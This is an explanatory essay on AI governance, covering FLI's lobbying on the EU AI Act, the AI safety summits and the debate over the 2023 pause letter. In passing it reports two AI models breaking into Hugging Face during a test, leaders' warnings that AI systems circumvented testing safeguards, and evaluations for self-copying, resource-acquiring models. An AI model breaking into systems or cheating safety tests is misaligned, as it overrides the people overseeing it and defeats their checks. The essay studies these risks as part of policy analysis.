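The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing. In draft rules of March 2026, it proposed that evaluators could examine a model's parameters and require the provider to turn off any logs that would reveal what they were testing. FLI welcomed both ideas. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) also asked for access to versions of a model without its safeguards, a public summary of each evaluation, and a ban on evaluators taking jobs with AI providers for a year afterwards.

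The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A month earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Benifei complained the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. He also describes an open letter in which civil society groups warned that the most demanding duties still depended on what providers declared about themselves.

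The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which were due to apply in August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to a Council of the EU press release, *Artificial Intelligence*. The rules for models, which the 2021 draft lacked, are therefore in force at the end of 2026, before those for high-risk uses.

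### Who answers for a hospital's chatbot?

Brakel's favourite example of the problem was a hospital that builds a chatbot on GPT-4 to communicate with its patients. In a November 2023 podcast interview, he said that under the original draft the hospital would have been liable for everything the chatbot produced, even if the hospital did not understand what it had bought.

The AI Act determines who must meet safety requirements and answer to regulators, while compensation for an injured patient falls mainly under product liability and national law. The duties under the Act also depend on what a hospital chatbot does. If it only gave out visiting hours, the 2021 draft would have required little more than telling patients that it was a machine. If it assessed symptoms, it could have counted as a medical device and been high-risk.

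Suppose the chatbot does assess symptoms and tells a patient with chest pain to wait a week for an appointment. Under the 2021 draft, the hospital would have been the provider, because it built the system and put it into service under its own name. The hospital would have had to show that the chatbot was accurate and robust and that its data were sound, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained GPT-4. OpenAI would have had few duties, if any. The Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* says the draft "effectively exempted" the makers of general-purpose models from several requirements. FLI had warned in 2022 that compliance might be technically impossible for companies in the hospital's position.

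The amendments that Brakel and Uuk proposed would have given both organisations duties. OpenAI would have needed a notified body to assess GPT-4 before selling it, and would have had to ask what the hospital planned to do with it. OpenAI could not have avoided these duties by ruling out medical use in the manual. The hospital would still have had to test the chatbot on medical questions, keep records and arrange human oversight. Regulators could have pursued OpenAI if GPT-4 was generally unreliable, and the hospital if it had let the chatbot turn patients away without a nurse checking its advice.

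The adopted Act also divides responsibility, but leaves more of it with the hospital. OpenAI must tell the hospital what the model can and cannot do. GPT-4 probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, so OpenAI would also have to test it for systemic risks, but these are large-scale risks and would not normally include bad advice to one patient. The hospital remains the provider of the chatbot and must meet the high-risk requirements itself. If the chatbot is a medical device, those requirements will not apply until August 2028, and the Commission may limit them where medical device law already has similar ones.

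The AI Office would supervise OpenAI's model, while a national authority would supervise the hospital's chatbot. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the office has sole charge of a system only if the same company or group made both the system and the model, and the system is not a medical device. Many countries were slow to prepare. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact.

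The hospital can complain to the AI Office if it believes that OpenAI has broken the rules for models. Uuk wants the Commission to keep complainants' names confidential by default, because a provider could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access. Brakel said in the interview that the negotiators had updated the Act to put responsibility in the right place, but for the hospital, the law they finally adopted does so only partly.

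### Bletchley and the summits that followed

The world summit that the twelve members had requested took place on 1 and 2 November 2023, though Britain convened it rather than von der Leyen and Biden. Brakel attended, and on the second morning he gave the interview that appears on the Future of Life Institute's podcast as *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*. He said that in February he would not have believed that governments would hold a summit on AI safety that year: "I would have laughed you out of the room". He was pleased that 28 countries had acknowledged potentially catastrophic risks, but noted that they had created no laws and no agencies to enforce them.

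FLI had recommended a second summit within six months, and South Korea agreed to host it, with France to follow six months later. Seoul hosted its summit on schedule in May 2024, but Paris did not host the next until February 2025, and New Delhi followed in February 2026. The subject also broadened, from the "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. The summits have continued after the first burst of interest, but they have not produced the binding agreements Brakel hoped for.

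He also welcomed China's presence, which FLI had strongly recommended. He said the British hosts had initially invited China only for the first day, then extended the invitation to the second, smaller meeting just before the summit. He thought the United States and China could find common ground on misuse and loss of control even if they disagreed about much else in AI policy. He feared that without a shared forum, each would gather its own group of countries around its own rules.

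Some companies and researchers at Bletchley favoured responsible scaling, in which a company promises to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated levels of danger. Brakel called Anthropic's version a helpful commitment but "a very narrow approach to AI governance". It did not require companies to register their models or settle who would pay for harm. He wanted enforceable rules for all companies because competition would limit what even a well-meaning one could do. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This is a kind of conditional pause, but each company decides when the condition is met and no government can enforce it.

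To limit training, Brakel proposed rules that would become stricter as a training run used more compute, with a hard cap at the top. He also wanted governments to find out who owned large amounts of computing power, and chip makers to consider ways of switching off large clusters. His interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that people would eventually be able to train a model like GPT-4 on a gaming computer. Brakel accepted that a cap would not last, but he thought giving lawmakers time was reason enough to pursue one.

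The cap is the closest thing to a pause that he proposed after the letter. It would have been stricter than the letter in one respect, because it would not have expired after six months. The EU's threshold, by contrast, only adds to a company's duties.

For the longer term, he wanted international bodies to do three jobs. The first was to develop advanced AI jointly under government oversight, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The work could be spread over several sites. A cap on private companies would also help here by stopping them from taking greater risks than the joint project.

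The second job was to build agreement on the evidence. Others at the summit were proposing an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Brakel was "not too excited" about the idea, because climate policy had moved slowly and industry had used a handful of papers to make the science look disputed. Governments have nevertheless made more progress on this than on his other two ideas. The Bletchley summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, and in 2025 the United Nations created a scientific panel on AI.

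Brakel thought the third job, enforcement, was the hardest. He wanted to start with the countries whose AI development posed the greatest risk to the world, because waiting for all 193 UN members would take too long. That is practical, but it leaves most of the world without a vote. Brakel had raised the same problem minutes earlier, when he pointed out that countries without nuclear weapons would suffer in a nuclear winter and had never been consulted.

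No such enforcement body exists. In November 2026 the EU was seeking a global pact on AI through the G7, the G20 and the UN, according to Uuk's newsletter. The civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders that month asked them to support a separate proposal from Canada for an international Technology Stability Board.

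## Objections to the letter and Brakel's replies

Some critics of the pause letter thought FLI had exaggerated what AI could do. Others shared FLI's fears but doubted that a six-month halt would help. Brakel answered several of these critics in interviews with the broadcasters France 24 and Euronews and on FLI's podcast. Tegmark answered others, most fully in *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe's AI policy?*, an online discussion held by the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung on 27 April 2023. Brakel did not take part in that discussion.

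### Hype and present harms

FLI's letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of large language models. Two days after the letter became news, the four publicly rejected FLI's use of their paper. They agreed with some of FLI's recommendations, including watermarks for synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

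DAIR, the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, published the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* in response to the letter. The statement says that FLI's phrase "powerful digital minds" made software seem responsible for what companies chose to do with it. BusinessWorld quotes the statement: "Accountability properly lies not with the artefacts but with their builders". The statement also says that talk of a future apocalypse drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

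The four also thought FLI had its priorities wrong because it was, in their words, a "longtermist organization" (quoted in Axbom, 2023). Longtermists believe that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Members of the European Parliament were milder in their criticism, calling parts of the letter alarmist.

Tegmark conceded in the Berlin discussion that FLI should perhaps have put "minds" in quotation marks. He said he had meant any system that pursues goals, and that nobody chased by a heat-seeking missile cares whether it is conscious. He was right that a machine can be dangerous without having a mind, but the four researchers wanted the public to look at the people who make and use such machines.

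Tegmark answered the charge of distraction by saying that nobody refuses to discuss climate change because it distracts from traffic accidents. He thought people could easily find more time for both kinds of AI risk by spending less time on the Kardashians. That may be true of the public, but a parliamentary committee has limited time to spend on a law.

Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, had a better answer, that lawmakers had dealt with both present harms and the risks of advanced AI. On the institute's podcast in November 2023, he said that President Biden's new executive order covered AI in housing, employment and education as well as safety tests of advanced models. He also discussed present harms at length, describing a scandal in the Netherlands, where the authorities had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The algorithm took account of people's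 second nationality and flagged some families without any grounds. The state made them repay as much as ten years of benefits at once, with interest.

Brakel told France 24 that the two camps seemed to agree on the solution. A policy brief on the AI Act from April 2023 is a good test of this claim. Gebru helped to lead it with colleagues from the AI Now Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and her own institute, and more than 50 organisations and individuals signed it. The signatories wanted the EU to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its development, because companies that build products on a model cannot repair all its faults. They also wanted to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard disclaimer. Brakel and Uuk made almost the same request three months later.

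The agreement was therefore real, but it was about the AI Act, and the brief did not propose a pause. Its signatories also warned that narrow evaluation methods could turn regulation into "a superficial checkbox exercise", whereas FLI wanted certificates that depended on auditors' tests. Brakel was right about who should carry the legal burden, but the critics had not accepted what FLI asked for in the letter.

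Some sceptics think events have settled the matter. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) notes that three years after the letter "humans are still around" and American unemployment is only 4.3%. Tegmark had said in Berlin that he did not expect GPT-4 to wipe anyone out but was worried about what would come "quite soon after it". Companies have since trained many stronger models, so GPT-4 was evidently not the last safe stopping point. But this is weaker evidence about future models. Even if AI had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next thirty years, three years without one would be the most likely result.

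### Elon Musk's money

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left it on poor terms in 2018 and founded a rival company, xAI, in the year of the letter, so he stood to gain if OpenAI stopped training. He also funded FLI through his foundation. The EU Transparency Register, in which lobbying organisations declare their funding, lists €3,531,696 from the Musk Foundation for 2021. This made the foundation FLI's largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

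Brakel replied to France 24 that FLI's largest donor was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. His statement and the register can both be right only if they cover different periods or FLI did not list every gift. Buterin certainly supported FLI, and its fellowships for young AI safety researchers are named after him. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, and called it "quite hilarious" that people thought Musk was using it to slow down a competitor.

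The dates also count against the theory. FLI had asked the EU to regulate general-purpose models in August 2021, when GPT-3 was the latest and OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT. The pause was also supposed to include every leading laboratory, so it would have applied to any leading laboratory Musk had built by then.

Mitchell's criticism is harder to answer. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said that the letter promoted priorities and a view of AI that benefited "the supporters of FLI". Her criticism does not depend on Musk having dictated any of the letter. If wealthy people who worry about extinction pay for research and lobbying on it, lawmakers will hear more about extinction than about badly paid data workers. Naming a different wealthy donor does not answer that. It is a good reason to ask who else lawmakers are hearing from, but not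 to think that FLI's arguments are wrong.

### Is the law too slow?

Gus Docker, who hosts FLI's podcast, suggested to Brakel that AI systems would have advanced by the time any law took effect. Brakel joked that the head of policy would obviously defend policy, but he conceded that democracies need time to deliberate and that the world would have "a potentially massive problem" if an uncontrollable system arrived before the law did. He still thought it irrational to give up on laws for that reason, and he wanted technical research to continue alongside them.

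He then argued that the slowness of government was a reason to begin early. When he joined FLI in 2021, many people in AI safety told him to leave policy for a few years. They planned to do more research first and call in the government once AI became really dangerous. Brakel found this "deeply frustrating", because a government cannot set up a department or hire experts overnight. He advised people starting a career in AI safety to join a government, since the AI companies already had safety teams.

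The AI Act's timeline supports both sides. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. By then GPT-4 was long out of date, which fits Docker's objection. But if the EU had started only when GPT-4 came out, the same process would have lasted until the middle of 2028.

A government can move faster without passing a new law. Biden issued his executive order within months of the letter, though it gave most of the enforcement to a standards institute that, as Brakel complained, "can't enforce anything". President Trump then revoked it. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration intervened within weeks. Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Fortune (2026) reports that officials did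 this with few rules and little transparency, which is roughly what one would expect of a government that had not built the institutions Brakel wanted.

Brakel also suggested using "constructive ambiguity" to make laws last longer. Legislators would state what they want and what they fear in fairly general terms, so that they need not start again whenever a new risk appears. He thought most companies would follow the intention of such a law and only a small minority would need punishing. This is optimistic, because a company with good lawyers can exploit a vague term such as "reasonable", and in the same interview he blamed the industry's lobbyists for delays and exemptions in the AI Act.

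### The danger of acting too early

Docker also asked whether governments were rushing to regulate before they understood the risks. Brakel answered that it is easier to loosen a strict law than to strengthen a weak one. He argued that once politicians have celebrated the first AI law, few will want to spend years on a revision that gets no press coverage. If a law turns out too strict, he said, society loses some benefits for "a couple of decades" and then repeals it.

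Docker replied that regulations often outlive their usefulness. Brakel accepted this but argued that people who see a substantial risk of extinction should tolerate some delay. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk uses before they had begun to apply, which gives Brakel some support on the first point. But it also means a strict law may not provide the lasting protection he hoped for.

The rest of his argument depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A rule is worth having if the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause, is greater than the loss from the delay. Suppose the rule delays AI's benefits by twenty years, and a catastrophe would be as bad as losing those benefits for a thousand years. The rule then has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 2 percentage points (20 / 1,000 = 0.02).

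| Chance of catastrophe without the rule | Share of the risk that the rule removes | Expected gain, in years of benefits | Cost of delay, in years of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Half | 50 | 20 |
| 10% | A tenth | 10 | 20 |
| 1% | All of it | 10 | 20 |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that Brakel's conclusion does not follow from the mere possibility of extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 1% could reject a twenty-year delay even if the rule worked perfectly. The answer also depends on how much value is given to the future. If extinction would mean losing a million years of benefits, almost any rule would justify the delay, because it would need to reduce the risk by only 0.002 percentage points. Gebru and her co-authors distrusted this kind of longtermist reasoning.

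Brakel did not give a probability of human extinction from AI. In Berlin, Tegmark cited a survey in which about half of AI researchers put it at 10% or more, and asked whether anyone would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Aircraft engineers can draw on test flights and a long record of crashes, but AI researchers have no such record for human extinction. The researchers' estimates justify concern, and probably some inexpensive precautions such as registering large models, but they are too uncertain to justify decades of delay on their own.

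Brakel also argued that people could still have most of AI's benefits in medicine, transport and science if governments restricted only the largest general systems, saying "you can have your cake and eat it". He pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, which had been hugely important to biology without the scaling that OpenAI and Anthropic relied on.

This works for benefits that a narrow system can deliver. It fits badly with Tegmark's description in Berlin of general intelligence as a way to cure diseases that people had not been smart enough to cure. If general systems become powerful enough to threaten humanity, they will probably also be able to do useful things that narrow ones cannot. Restricting them could still be wise, but it would mean giving up more benefits than Brakel suggested.

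### Would rules protect the largest companies?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked American politicians to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Critics suspected that the leading companies wanted rules that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow. Brakel said he worried about this "somewhat", and compared AI to medicine. People could once sell any potion and promise that it would make hair grow back. Now a medicine needs a licence, so fewer people can sell one, and society accepts that because the products are safer.

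The reply honestly admits the drawback, but the comparison assumes that regulators can tell a good product from a bad one. A drug company can run a trial and count how many patients recover. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that same week that only a few dozen people could test AI models properly for dangerous abilities, and that their tests did not cover everything people feared (Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023)). Until the tests improve, a licence could keep out small companies without making anybody much safer.

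How much a rule would reduce competition also depends on what it covers. Tegmark estimated in Berlin that training a model like GPT-4 might cost $100 million or more. Few companies can afford that even without regulation, so a limit on the largest training runs would exclude hardly any others. He feared that without intervention, the first company whose AI matched human abilities would become the biggest monopoly in history. The objection applies more to FLI's proposal for audits, because it would have covered every general-purpose model, including small ones.

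Brakel called open-source models "possibly the toughest question in AI governance". Anyone can download and change such a model, which spreads power but lets users remove its safeguards. He wanted to restrict the most dangerous ones, as the United States restricts information about building nuclear weapons, and expected that most models would face no limits. He also recommended a paper by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, on the commercial motives behind Meta's support for open source. As he summarized it, outside developers could improve Meta's models for free, and Meta could then build its own products on the results.

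Those motives do not remove the tension. Brakel acknowledged that "you can't exactly have it both ways", and hoped that governments would use a joint project like CERN to supervise the few powerful systems they allowed. No such project exists, so for now the argument depends mostly on the comparison with medicine.

### Why six months?

Schuett thought dangerous models might well justify a pause, but called FLI's proposal "not particularly realistic" and its length arbitrary. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper he co-wrote, a pause starts when a model fails a test:

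1. Developers test their models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops certain research and development.
3. The other developers are notified and stop related work too.

Work would resume once the developer had shown that the model was safe enough. In the Marketplace interview, Schuett gave the example of a model that can copy itself and acquire money or computing power. Testers would check for this ability through smaller tasks, such as opening a bitcoin wallet or solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A model that could do these tasks might spread across the internet like a virus, so the developers would have a specific reason to stop and a problem to solve. There could be many such pauses, or none if the models proved harmless.

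This design is better than FLI's in most respects. It would not hold up work for six months over a harmless model, or let the pause end while a model was still dangerous. Researchers would also have the more advanced model to study during the pause. But the design depends on tests that Schuett himself said did not yet exist for every danger. A pause that begins only after a failed test is also of little use if the model can cheat. In September 2026, 22 political leaders and ministers warned in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) that AI systems had been "circumventing testing safeguards".

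Both plans also had a legal problem. Schuett thought that competing laboratories probably could not sign an agreement to pause without breaking antitrust law, which forbids some kinds of cooperation between competitors. He thought an outside auditor working for all the laboratories might avoid this problem, and he ultimately wanted governments to enforce the tests. A day later, seven months after FLI had asked for this kind of coordination between laboratories, Docker asked Brakel about antitrust, and Brakel said he would need a lawyer to answer.

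No laboratory stopped. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) admits in *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later* that "a pause never materialized" and that the race had, if anything, intensified. By then, Meta had released Llama 2 and Anthropic had released Claude 2. Interviewed by Hurst for the Euronews article *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*, Brakel said FLI had not expected so strong a response from the press and governments. He hoped governments meeting at Bletchley would step in where companies had refused to slow down. He also correctly predicted that attention would soon move from generative AI to "agentic AI", which makes decisions and acts by itself.

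Some signatories had wanted publicity at least as much as a pause. Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that it was important to raise awareness quickly because laws take time. FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn said in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that he had wanted to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. The psychologist Gary Marcus was less satisfied. He saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", with no new laws and no company willing to be open about its training data.

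Six months was a reasonable choice if the aim was publicity, because it was long enough to sound serious and cautious people would still sign. There was little justification for it as a safety measure. FLI admitted in its April brief that governments might need longer, and it never showed what the laboratories could make safe in that time.

FLI dropped the fixed period in its next major appeal. On 22 October 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI experts, politicians urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Decoder quotes Stuart Russell, who signed both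 appeals, as saying that this was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

Schuett's complaint about an arbitrary length does not apply to the new appeal, because the ban would end once its conditions were met. But FLI replaced one vague boundary with another. Researchers could at least compare a new model with GPT-4, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence to compare it with. A laboratory could keep training larger models and say each time that the next one would not be a superintelligence. It is also unclear who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how many could disagree.

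Brakel chose a more specific target in September 2026, when he responded to the leaders' call. The leaders had asked for mandatory tests before release and for governments to explore an international institution, but not for a halt to any kind of development. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) urged countries to press companies to limit "recursive self improvement" immediately, until research had made it safe. Recursive self improvement is the use of AI to build better AI, which can then build a still better version. Tegmark had warned in Berlin that each round might take a week or an hour instead of the years human researchers need, and that people could lose control before they noticed a problem.

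This is closer to Schuett's position than to the 2023 letter, because it names a dangerous activity and ties the limit to a safety condition. It also allows companies to train larger models by other means. But Brakel did not say how much AI assistance would count as self-improvement, which matters because programmers widely use AI to write code. He also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. By Ansari's account, such hardware is years from wide use, so it could not help enforce the immediate limit Brakel wants.
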